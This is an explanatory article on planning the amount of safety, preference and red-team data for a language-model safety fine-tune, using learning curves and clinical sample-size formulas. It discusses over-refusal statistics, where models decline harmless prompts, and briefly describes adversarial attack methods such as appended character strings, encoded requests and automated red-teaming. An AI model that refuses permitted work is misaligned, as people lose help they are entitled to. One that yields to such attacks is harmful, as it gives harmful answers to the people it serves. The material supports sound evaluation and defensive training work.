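# Planning how much preference and red-team data a safety fine-tune needs

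## What a safety fine-tune is and what a data forecast has to predict

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large body of general writing. Developers then train it further on smaller, purpose-made datasets so that it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. A safety fine-tune is the part of this further training that changes how the model handles harmful requests, borderline requests that only sound harmful, and adversarial requests designed to get around its training. Afterwards, the model should decline harmful requests or answer them safely, help with harmless ones, and keep doing both when someone tries to trick it.

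Labelled data is often the main cost, and a developer usually has to order it before knowing how much is enough. The developer may order too little, miss the target and have to collect more, or may pay for labels that hardly change the model. A forecast would use a pilot, meaning a small set of labelled data and a few training runs, to predict how much data the full fine-tune needs.

### The training data and who supplies it

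A safety example pairs a harmful or borderline prompt with the response the developer wants, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce that response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that people at data vendors produced most of Meta's safety examples. Their work contained errors and inconsistencies, especially where the safety policy was subtle, and Meta built AI-assisted annotation tools to help check it. Meta also collected borderline prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend, and trained the model to answer them helpfully. Without these examples, a model can easily learn to refuse any prompt that contains the word "steal".

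A preference comparison is one label saying which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Comparisons suit matters of degree. For example, two refusals may both be safe, but one lectures the user while the other points to somewhere useful. Developers can use comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score responses, and then tune the language model towards high scores. Or they can tune the language model on the pairs directly, which is called direct preference optimization. Meta did this with its harmful and borderline prompts. The labels come from people or from another AI model following a written policy. In 2025, OpenAI described a related method it used to train GPT-5. The method penalises responses that break the safety policy, more heavily for clear or severe breaches, and rewards the rest according to how helpful they are. The model writes the responses itself, so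 nobody has to supply an example answer for each prompt.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. They might add a string of odd characters after a harmful request, or translate the request into a computer encoding. Training on such inputs together with safe responses teaches the model to respond safely to disguised requests. Adversarial examples are one kind of red-team data, the wider term for prompts that people or programs produce to make a model misbehave. Programs now do much of the work of producing these prompts. Meta mutated existing prompts to follow new lines of attack and used a search algorithm, Rainbow Teaming, to spread the attacks over many topics and styles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training against an automated red-teaming agent. When a program writes the attacks, spending shifts from annotators'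 hours towards computing time, and the number of examples becomes a poorer guide to the budget.

### The target rates, and why one is never enough

The unsafe rate is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts the model declines. These rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a harmful prompt safely, for instance by warning the user or answering a harmless version of the question. The over-refusal rate is the share of *harmless* test prompts the model declines. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes the intended failure.

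Suppose a planner tests three models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 harmless prompts and 200 attacked prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety fine-tune | 30% (60) | 60% (120) | 1% (2) | 60% (120) |
| After a useful safety fine-tune | 2% (4) | 85% (170) | 4% (8) | 5% (10) |
| Refuses every prompt | 0% (0) | 100% (200) | 100% (200) | 0% (0) |

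If the only target is an unsafe rate of at most 2%, a model that refuses everything passes by a wider margin than a useful one. It also scores perfectly on refusal rate and attack success rate, so adding targets for those doesn't help. Such a model needs almost no training data, since a few lines of code that print a fixed refusal would do as well. Forecasting the data needed to meet a safety target is therefore trivial unless the plan also sets a ceiling on over-refusal. Meta's Llama 3 team treated false refusal as a "counter-metric" for the same reason. A ceiling on over-refusal isn't enough by itself either, because a model that answers everything meets it.

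The conflict between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones is less apparent across models than within one model. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 models with downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Airavata-7B declined 40.7% of harmless prompts on a benchmark of borderline requests and still complied harmfully on 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates under 1%. These results are good evidence that heavy refusal does not make a model safe and that a model can keep both rates low. They are weaker evidence about a single fine-tune, because the 21 models also differ in their developers, data and training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* points out that increasing one model's refusal of harmful prompts can also increase its refusal of harmless look-alikes,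 so a planner working with one model should expect the trade-off.

An attack success rate also needs a stated number of tries. An attacker who succeeds on a given prompt with probability $p$ per try succeeds at least once in $k$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p$ = 1%, that is about 10% after ten tries and 98% after 392, a number taken from a published comparison of two attacks on the same Llama 2 model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines that comparison, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher rate drew 392 responses per prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the other drew a single response, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better. A usable target therefore includes the number of tries, as in "at most 5% in ten tries". OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports its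 multi-turn attack tests this way, as a function of how many attempts the attacker gets.

A safety fine-tune cannot change refusals that come from a separate classifier, which may block a prompt before the model answers it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 had an over-refusal rate of 23.6% on a hard set of benign prompts, with 17.4 points coming from the classifier and only 6.2 from the model's own written refusals. A forecast fitted to the combined rate would wrongly attribute the classifier's effect to the fine-tune.

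### Harmfulness and refusal can point in different directions

The unsafe rate and the refusal rate measure different things, so a planner has to pick one before the pilot, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same models both ways in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a general instruction-following set and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Their safety test combined 1,840 questions from several benchmarks. One automated judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged harmful answers, and a second judge labelled each answer as complying or refusing.

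Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, which means many answers neither refused nor did harm. For the smallest model, Llama-1B, the two scores often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling and compliance rising overall from the first pass to the fifth. A developer reading only one score would have concluded that training was making the model safer if that score was harmfulness, and less safe if it was compliance.

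These were ordinary fine-tunes with no safety data, and the worst disagreement came from a model whose answers may have been too incoherent to judge well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that Llama Guard marked another model's largely meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe, after that model had overfitted to a multiple-choice task. But *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports the mismatch on a larger scale. Refusal and harmfulness scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, about one in ten. In 92% of these disagreements, the answer contained no explicit refusal and Llama Guard rated it safe.

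The practical remedy is to use finer labels. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts answers into refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherence, and counts both refusal and deflection as safe. A high refusal rate is the wrong target for a developer who trains a model to give safe partial help, as OpenAI does.

Judges also make errors, and these may not cancel out when two systems are compared. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail on half of all attacks and a judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "safe" on the other. A judge could similarly distort the comparison between a small pilot model and the final one if more training changes the style of the answers.

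### The planning problem

With the rates fixed, the question has a precise form. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, stated it for computer vision. A developer has an initial data set $D_0$ and a model whose score after training on it, $V(D_0)$, falls short of a target $V^*$. The task is to find the smallest number $\hat{n}$ of additional examples such that

$$V(D_0 \cup \hat{D}) \ge V^*, \qquad |\hat{D}| = \hat{n},$$

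within a fixed number of collection rounds, because every round costs time and money to start. Statisticians who build clinical risk models ask much the same question about patients, and have formulas for it.

Carrying this over to a safety fine-tune is an inference, and it takes one change. There is no single score to push above a line. Write $U(n)$, $O(n)$ and $A_k(n)$ for the unsafe rate, the over-refusal rate and the attack success rate in $k$ tries after training on $n$ examples. The planner then wants the smallest $n$ for which

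$$U(n) \le u^*, \qquad O(n) \le o^*, \qquad A_k(n) \le a^*.$$

In Lucas and colleagues' version, more data always helps, so every $n$ above the smallest sufficient one also works, but that may not hold here. If all the new examples are refusals of harmful prompts, $U$ falls while $O$ may rise, and only a narrow range of sizes, or none, may satisfy all three conditions. The obvious way to widen that range is to add borderline examples with helpful answers, so $n$ has to be split into a separate count for each kind of data.

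The phrase "sample size" causes trouble at this point, because the literature uses it for four different counts:

- the number of training examples, which is the $n$ above;
- the number of preference comparisons, which can far exceed the number of prompts, since four responses to one prompt yield six possible pairs;
- the number of attack attempts per harmful request, the $k$ above, which makes the test harder and teaches the model nothing;
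- the number of test prompts, which decides how precisely anyone can measure the rates and has no effect on the model.

Without changing the model, a developer could double the number of test prompts and get the same unsafe rate, or double the number of attack attempts and get a much higher success rate.

### The learning curve

What connects $n$ to the rates is the learning curve, performance as a function of the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an average. Let $S_n$ be a random training set of size $n$, $A(S_n)$ the model that a training method $A$ produces from it, and $R$ that model's expected error on new cases. The curve is then

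$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right].$$

The average matters because two training sets of the same size can produce models of different quality, so one run per size may mislead. Many researchers also use "learning curve" to mean a plot of error against passes through one fixed data set. Viering and Loog call that a training curve, and a planner cannot use it to decide how much data to buy.

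Here is an invented learning curve for the unsafe rate.

| Safety examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 30% | 29% | 27% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 3.6% |

The curve falls slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens out. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) described the same three phases for models trained from scratch. At first there is too little data to beat guessing, then error falls steadily along a power law, and finally it reaches a floor that more data of the same kind does not lower. The floor was partly conjecture in 2017, since the experiments had reached it only on toy problems. Wrong labels are one cause of a floor, so the inconsistencies Meta found in its vendors' work matter for planning as well as for quality.

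A fine-tune seems to have a slow start even though its model already knows a great deal, so guessing alone cannot explain it. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) found a "pre-power phase" before the power phase in fine-tuning curves, and the amount of data needed to leave the first phase varied between data sets. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases. Both works tracked test loss, a measure of how well the model predicts the desired text, so their results don't establish whether an unsafe rate passes through the same phases at the same data sizes.

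Estimating the unsafe rate at 800 examples from the invented curve is interpolation. If the curve falls steadily, the rate must lie between the 15% and 7% measured on either side, and almost any smooth line through the measured points will give a good enough estimate. Forecasting is extrapolation, so there is no measurement beyond the predicted point to constrain the estimate. In a pilot that stops at 1,600 examples, the last fourfold increase in data, from 400 examples, cut the unsafe rate from 15% to 7%. If every further fourfold increase cut the rate by the same ratio, it would drop below 2% before 25,600 examples. On the full invented curve, it is still 3.6% there and barely falling.

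Errors in the predicted rate matter more where the curve is flat, because the planner uses the curve to find how many examples a target rate requires. An error of 0.2 percentage points shifts that number by about 5 between 100 and 400 examples, but by about 9,600 between 6,400 and 25,600, where the curve is flatter. Ambitious safety targets tend to lie on the flat part.

Theory offers limited help in choosing the line. Viering and Loog found no universal curve shape in their review, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that three different mechanisms can generate similar-looking power-law curves, so a good fit is not enough to identify the mechanism or predict when the power law will stop holding. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested curves from 265 data sets and found that about 14% departed significantly from a smooth decline. In some, error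 rose as data grew, and in others it dropped suddenly after a long flat stretch. They studied mostly classical methods on tabular data, so the 14% does not transfer to language models, but the result does show that error does not always decline smoothly. Viering and Loog recommend fitting the curve to only the smaller training sizes and checking whether it predicts the larger ones, which any pilot can do.

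## Sample-size formulas from clinical prediction research

Fitting a learning curve requires a pilot. Clinical researchers often have to justify a sample size before they recruit any patients, so they use formulas that need only a few advance guesses about the study. These formulas work quite well for a safety system's small classifier for harmful prompts. They are a poor fit for the fine-tune itself because they require the number of predictors, and there is no agreed number for a fine-tuned language model.

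### Overfitted risk models and the rule of ten

A clinical prediction model estimates someone's risk of an outcome, such as dying within a year, from predictors such as age and blood results. For a yes/no outcome, the usual method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors to get the log-odds of the outcome:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p.$$

Here $\pi$ is the person's risk, the $x$ values are the predictors, the $\beta$ values are their weights and $\alpha$ is the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk. Researchers choose the weights that make the observed outcomes most likely. With few patients and many predictors, the weights also fit chance patterns in the sample. The model is then overfitted, and its predictions for new patients are too close to 100% for those at high risk and too close to zero for those at low risk.

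The shrinkage factor is the number a model's weights are multiplied by so that its predictions fit new data better. A factor of 1 means no overfitting. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, describe a model that predicts death within a year for diabetic patients starting dialysis. Its developers had data on 394 patients, of whom 84 died, and estimated a shrinkage factor of 0.903. Applying it reduced the weight for smoking from 0.631 to 0.570.

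For decades, researchers tried to prevent overfitting by following the rule of thumb that a study needs at least ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. With 20 predictors and an outcome that affects 10% of patients, the rule requires 200 events, which means 2,000 patients. Strictly, the rule should count the model's weights instead of its predictors, since a predictor with three categories needs two weights.

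The evidence for requiring ten events per predictor is weak. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compared three well-known simulation studies and found that only one supported the rule. Another had found serious problems mainly at two to four events per predictor, and the third had found problems even above ten. In their own simulations, which covered 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each, van Smeden and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to separation, which occurs when the predictors perfectly distinguish events from non-events. The fitting procedure then has no finite answer, because larger weights always fit better, and a few such data sets can dominate the average across simulations. Results therefore depended on how each research team detected and handled these data sets. The errors in the weights also depended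 on the total number of patients, which the rule leaves out.

### The three criteria

Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with three calculations, and the largest answer is the minimum sample size.

**Limiting overfitting.** The derivation starts from the likelihood-ratio statistic, $LR = 2(\ln L_{\text{model}} - \ln L_{\text{null}})$. It compares how probable the observed outcomes are under the fitted model and under a model with only an intercept. A useless predictor still raises $LR$ by about 1 on average, because its weight fits chance patterns. With $p$ predictors, $p/LR$ is therefore roughly the share of the fit that comes from chance, and the shrinkage factor is approximately

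$$S = 1 - \frac{p}{LR}.$$

Nobody knows $LR$ before collecting data, so Riley and colleagues rewrite it using the Cox–Snell $R^2$, a measure of fit per person that equals $1 - e^{-LR/n}$ in the data used for fitting. Overfitting inflates that apparent value, and multiplying it by $S$ gives the value to expect in new people. Substituting and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1 - \dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}, \qquad S = 0.9,$$

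where

- $n$ is the number of people in the data set;
- $p$ is the number of candidate predictor weights, including any that the researchers try and later drop;
- $S$ is the target shrinkage factor;
- $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell $R^2$ the researchers expect in new people.

**Limiting the gap in fit.** For a yes/no outcome, the Cox–Snell $R^2$ cannot reach 1. If a share $\phi$ of people have the outcome, its maximum is

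$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \left(\phi^{\phi}(1-\phi)^{1-\phi}\right)^2.$$

Dividing by this maximum gives the Nagelkerke $R^2$, which runs from 0 to 1. Riley and colleagues want its apparent value to exceed its adjusted value, the one expected in new people, by at most 0.05. That requires

$$S \ge \frac{R^2}{R^2 + 0.05\,R^2_{\max}}.$$

If the right-hand side is above 0.9, it replaces 0.9 in the formula for $n$.

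**Estimating the overall risk.** The sample must also pin down the prevalence $\phi$ to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \phi(1-\phi).$$

Two cases from the 2018 paper show how far the required sample size can be from ten events per predictor. A model for diagnosing Chagas disease with 24 predictors needs 668 patients, or 4.8 events per predictor. A model for recurrent blood clots with 25 predictors needs 4,286 patients, or 23 events per predictor. The models have almost the same number of predictors, but the expected $R^2$ is 0.288 for Chagas disease and only 0.051 for clots. When the signal is weak, chance accounts for more of the fit, so researchers need more patients to find the real pattern.

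Ensor's free R package *pmsampsize* does these calculations. Many researchers still skip them, according to the systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*.

### A classifier that flags harmful prompts

Suppose a developer wants a logistic regression that flags harmful prompts before they reach a language model. The model has 20 predictors, such as the prompt's length and scores for various topics, and 10% of prompts are harmful. The developer also has to guess how well the model will fit. Riley and colleagues suggest a Nagelkerke $R^2$ of 0.15 when nothing better is known, and 0.5 when some predictors measure the outcome or its causes directly. A prompt's wording is fairly direct evidence of harm, so the developer uses 0.5. With $\phi$ = 0.1, the maximum Cox–Snell $R^2$ is 0.478, so the assumed value is half of that, 0.239.

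| Criterion | Calculation | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | $S$ = 0.9 | 648 |
| Gap in fit | $S$ = 0.239 / (0.239 + 0.05 × 0.478) = 0.909 | 722 |
| Overall risk | 1,536.64 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 139 |

The developer needs 722 labelled prompts, of which about 72 would be harmful. This gives 3.6 events per predictor, whereas the rule of ten would have required 2,000 prompts. A later guide, *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020), adds a fourth calculation, which limits the average error in predicted risks to 0.05. Here it requires only about 520 prompts, so the developer still needs 722.

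The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed fit. With a Nagelkerke $R^2$ of 0.15 instead of 0.5, the same classifier needs 2,409 prompts. A cautious developer would plan with the lower value or label a small batch first to estimate the fit.

The overall-risk criterion needs more care in safety work than in most of medicine, because harmful prompts may be rare. At a prevalence of 1%, it requires only 16 prompts, which would most likely include no harmful ones. A margin of error of half a percentage point would be more useful and requires 1,522 prompts. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users send. A developer who adds red-team data to get more harmful examples will have to correct the model's intercept before relying on the predicted risks.

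Real safety classifiers often have far more than 20 inputs. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes one that takes the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, the 4,096 numbers the model computes at the last token of a prompt. The required sample grows in proportion to $p$, so a logistic regression on all 4,096 numbers would need about 148,000 labelled prompts under the same assumptions. The paper's classifier is a small neural network with more weights than inputs, so counting every weight would give an even larger sample size.

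The large number reflects a real risk of overfitting. With 722 prompts and 4,096 predictors, an unrestricted logistic regression can practically always find weights that separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data would therefore be no evidence that it can classify new prompts. But the calculation becomes absurd when $p$ is the number of weights in the language model. For 8 billion weights, it gives about 288 billion labelled prompts.

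### Counting predictors in a fine-tuned model

Developers have made models noticeably safer with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, so the number of weights must be the wrong value for $p$. The derivation assumes that the data alone determine every weight, but a fine-tune starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language and harm, and it usually changes them only slightly. It is hard to translate that small change into a value for $p$.

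Clinical researchers face a simple version of this problem when they update an existing model. Riley and colleagues count only the weights they re-estimate from the new data. If researchers adjust only the intercept, the sample only has to be large enough to estimate the overall risk. If they also multiply all the old weights by one common constant, that constant counts as a single predictor. Rescaled this way for a new product, the 20-predictor classifier would need 139 prompts instead of 722. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning only if researchers fix in advance what may change, and in an ordinary full fine-tune every weight may change.

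For a classifier on hidden states, the developer could reduce $p$ by compressing the 4,096 numbers into 20 principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, without looking at the harm labels. Then $p$ is 20, though the expected fit may be lower because some of the discarded directions may carry information about harm. If the developer instead picked the 20 numbers that best predicted the labels, $p$ would still be 4,096, because all 4,096 were candidates.

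Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also restrict a fine-tune. The original weights stay frozen, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters instead of $dk$. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank 1 was enough for the best balance between safety and reasoning when the training data were refusals. At rank 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. With the classifier's other assumptions, the formula still gives about 295,000 examples for that one matrix, and a model has many. The rank-1 result is good evidence that a refusal fine-tune needs only a simple change to the weights, but the adapter's parameter count is still a poor value for $p$.

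A smaller value for $p$ comes from research on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values with which fine-tuning still works nearly as well as usual. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only a short list of numbers and used a fixed random projection to spread their effect over all of a model's weights. With 200 numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its full fine-tuned performance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Setting $p$ = 200 in the worked example gives about 7,200 examples, which developers could collect.

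Planning a safety fine-tune on that figure would be a mistake. A developer can measure the intrinsic dimension only by fine-tuning repeatedly on labelled data, which is the data the forecast was meant to budget for. The 90% threshold is too lenient for an ambitious safety target, and the value of 200 comes from one classification task. Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, so the formula gives a smaller data requirement for a larger model if $p$ is the intrinsic dimension, but a larger one if $p$ is the number of weights.

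Penalties give yet another count. A ridge penalty discourages large weights, and statisticians describe its effect with an effective number of predictors,

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{d_j}{d_j + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $d_j$ is the amount of information in the data about the $j$-th direction of the weights. Directions with little information hardly count, so $p_{\text{eff}}$ can be far below $p$. But developers normally choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on the data, so they don't know $p_{\text{eff}}$ when they place the order. Riley and colleagues add a warning about small samples. The estimate of how much penalty a model needs is itself imprecise, and it tends to be too low when the model fits well by luck, which is when overfitting is worst.

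Even with a correct $p$, the formula would be hard to apply to a safety fine-tune, because training a model that writes text has no obvious equivalent of the prevalence or the expected $R^2$. The formula also gives the sample size needed to keep a classifier's predicted risks from being badly overconfident, whereas the planner needs to know how much data will bring the unsafe rate below, say, 2% without too much over-refusal. No published safety fine-tune appears to have used these sample-size criteria to set its data budget.

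### Two studies that disagree about the formula

The formula does apply to a harmful-prompt classifier, but two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether the sample sizes it gives are right.

In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated data, for which they knew every person's true risk. They fitted ordinary logistic regressions with 10 predictors and measured the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme. A sample size passed if the average slope was at least 0.90 and the chance of a slope below 0.80 was at most 20%. They varied how well the predictors could distinguish people with the outcome from people without it, measured by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random person from the first group gets a higher score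 than a random person from the second, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results when 10% of people have the outcome.

| AUC | Formula | Needed in simulation | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,857 | 1,746 | 6% too high |
| 0.75 | 1,143 | 1,267 | 10% too low |
| 0.80 | 755 | 904 | 16% too low |
| 0.85 | 519 | 769 | 33% too low |
| 0.90 | 366 | 693 | 47% too low |

Liang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to near-separation. At an AUC of 0.90, about 35% of the data sets of the formula's size produced extreme fitted values, such as a risk within one in a million of 0 or 1, although the software reported no failure. Extreme predictions that happen to be right inflate $LR$, so $1 - p/LR$ comes out too close to 1 and the formula gives too small a sample. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because at an AUC of 0.80 the formula was already 16%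 too low, even though practically no data sets produced such extreme values.

The worked classifier is close to the worst row of the table. With 10 predictors instead of 20, the formula would give 361 prompts, almost the same as the 366 it gives at an AUC of 0.90. If it falls short by the same proportion with 20 predictors, the developer needs about 1,370 prompts rather than 722. This is a rough extrapolation because Liang and colleagues tested only 10 predictors, all independent of one another. The formula could fall even further short for a better classifier, because harmful and harmless prompts would be closer to separable.

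Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*, found much larger errors in the opposite direction. They used 13 real health data sets, each with at least 250,000 usable records, and ensemble models, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each data set, they trained a model on the full training data to find the best achievable AUC. They then trained models on 2,300 random samples of different sizes and found the size at which 80% of models would reach at least 85% of that AUC. They give three examples, all for the ensemble method LightGBM, and compare the formula with their own calculator.

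| Data set | Truly needed | Riley formula | Their calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian health survey | 100 | 3,667 | 855 |
| Canadian COVID-19 records | 670 | 19,168 | 450 |
| Washington State hospital discharges, 2007 | 1,410 | 662,957 | 444 |

Mitsakakis and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the formula to set minimum sample sizes for such models. Their own calculator's estimates are much closer, but still more than eight times too high for the survey and about three times too low for the hospital data.

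Both studies can be right, mainly because they set different targets. Liang and colleagues required predicted risks that are not too extreme. Mitsakakis and colleagues looked only at ranking, and a model can rank people well while exaggerating every risk. Their target is also lenient, because a model passes if it reaches 85% of the best AUC. If the best AUC is 0.80, a model passes at 0.68, and if the best is 0.65, it passes at 0.55, barely better than guessing. For the health survey, the formula's sample size of 3,667 with 11 predictors implies an expected Nagelkerke $R^2$ of only about 0.04. When the signal is that weak, a model needs thousands of people to predict risks reliably but may need very few to reach 85% of a modest AUC.

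The models also differ. Liang and colleagues used no penalty, which is the case the formula was designed for, while Mitsakakis and colleagues tuned their ensembles to limit overfitting. A penalty can make a large difference even for logistic regression. In a stroke data set with 15 predictors and the formula's recommended 1,492 patients, Liang and colleagues measured an average calibration slope of 0.80 without a penalty and 1.01 with a ridge penalty. In this example, the penalty improved the predicted risks but barely changed how well the model ranked patients, with an AUC of 0.796 without the penalty and 0.794 with it.

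The hospital data also raise the problem of counting predictors. The model used only 8 variables, but some had so many categories that the formal count was 11,000. Mitsakakis and colleagues converted these variables into a compact numerical form before training. With $p$ = 8 and the same expected fit, the formula would have given about 480 patients, which is too few, whereas the formal count gave hundreds of times too many. The appropriate count is somewhere in between, because the conversion resembled methods that use the outcome labels. Part of the formula's overestimate therefore came from setting $p$ too high.

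The right target for a harmful-prompt classifier depends on its use. If staff review every prompt with a predicted risk above 30%, the predicted risks have to be accurate, and Liang and colleagues' results are the better guide. If the classifier blocks the highest-scoring prompts, ranking matters more, but 85% of the best AUC is too low a target. Suppose the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.98, and another reaches 85% of that, or 0.83. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, then at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts, the best classifier wrongly flags about 10% of harmless ones and the other flags about 61%.

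Liang and colleagues advise researchers who expect a high AUC to treat the sample size from the formula as a starting point. Before collecting data, the researchers should simulate several hundred data sets of that size, fit the planned model to each, and increase the sample size if too many of the fitted models are overconfident.

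## Simulating the required sample size with a chosen probability of success

The clinical formulas are meant to give a model that is well calibrated on average, but a developer collects one data set and releases one model. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, measured how far individual models can fall from that average. In each of eight simulated settings with 10 predictors, they drew 500 data sets of the size the formula recommends and fitted a logistic regression to each. In one setting, the median calibration slope was 0.87, close to the target of 0.9, but the middle 95% of slopes ranged from 0.68 (badly overconfident) to 1.12 (slightly underconfident).

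Penalties did not remove the spread. In the same setting, a lasso penalty, which shrinks the weights and sets some to zero, moved the median to 1.01 but widened the range to 0.77–1.42, because each data set gives a different estimate of how strong the penalty should be. More data helped in Martin and colleagues' analysis of intensive-care records, where the estimated unpenalised slope was 0.90 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.05) with the recommended 2,590 patients and 0.99 (0.94 to 1.03) with all 28,859.

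### The mean criterion and the assurance criterion

Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish two versions of the planning problem. Let $D_n$ be a random training set of size $n$, $M(D_n)$ the performance in the whole population of the model trained on it, and $M^*$ the target. Under the mean criterion, the required sample size is the smallest $n$ for which

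$$\mathbb{E}_{D_n}\left[M(D_n)\right] \ge M^*.$$

Under the assurance criterion, it is the smallest $n$ for which

$$P_{D_n}\left(M(D_n) \ge M^*\right) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen probability of success, often 80%. At 80%, the 20th percentile of performance has to reach the target. For an unsafe rate, where lower is better, the 80th percentile has to be at or below the ceiling.

In a hypothetical example, 100 developers each collect 2,000 safety examples in the same way and fine-tune the same model. Their unsafe rates follow a bell curve with an average of 1.8% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the ceiling is 2%, the plan satisfies the mean criterion, yet about 34 of the 100 developers miss the ceiling. If 4,000 examples lowered the average to 1.6% and the standard deviation to 0.4 points, only about 16 would miss it, and the plan would satisfy the assurance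 criterion at 80%.

A safety fine-tune has at least three ceilings, for the unsafe rate, the over-refusal rate and the attack success rate. With an 80% chance of meeting each ceiling, a planner has only a 51% chance of meeting all three if the outcomes are independent (0.8³ = 0.512). The chance drops to 40%, the lowest possible, if no two ceilings are ever missed together, which is plausible given the trade-off between the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate. A 93.4% chance of meeting each ceiling guarantees at least an 80% chance of meeting all three, however the outcomes are related.

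### Four sources of randomness

Shamsutdinova and colleagues list four reasons why a model's measured performance varies. The third column below is an inference from their clinical list.

| Source | In a clinical model | In a safety fine-tune | Does more training data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Patients with the same risk can fare differently | The model can answer one prompt differently on two tries | No, or only indirectly |
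| Training sample | Different patients lead to different weights | Different examples lead to different behaviour | Yes |
| Fitting | Some methods make random choices during training | Training takes the examples in a random order | Not fully, though averaging several models helps |
| Test sample | The validation study has a limited number of patients | The test has a limited number of prompts | No, this takes more test prompts |

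Some of these effects are large in language models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the most predictable setting for generating text, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Randomness in fine-tuning also affects results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tunes that differed only in the seed, a number that controls a program's random choices. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of this gap comes from random sampling of the answers, and the training data were general instructions, not safety data.

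*Safety for Whom?* (2026) is closer to the planner's problem because it compares two seeds for each of three safety recipes on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for the unsafe rate and 8.0 for over-refusal on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, but a planner should expect the over-refusal ceiling to be the hardest target to meet.

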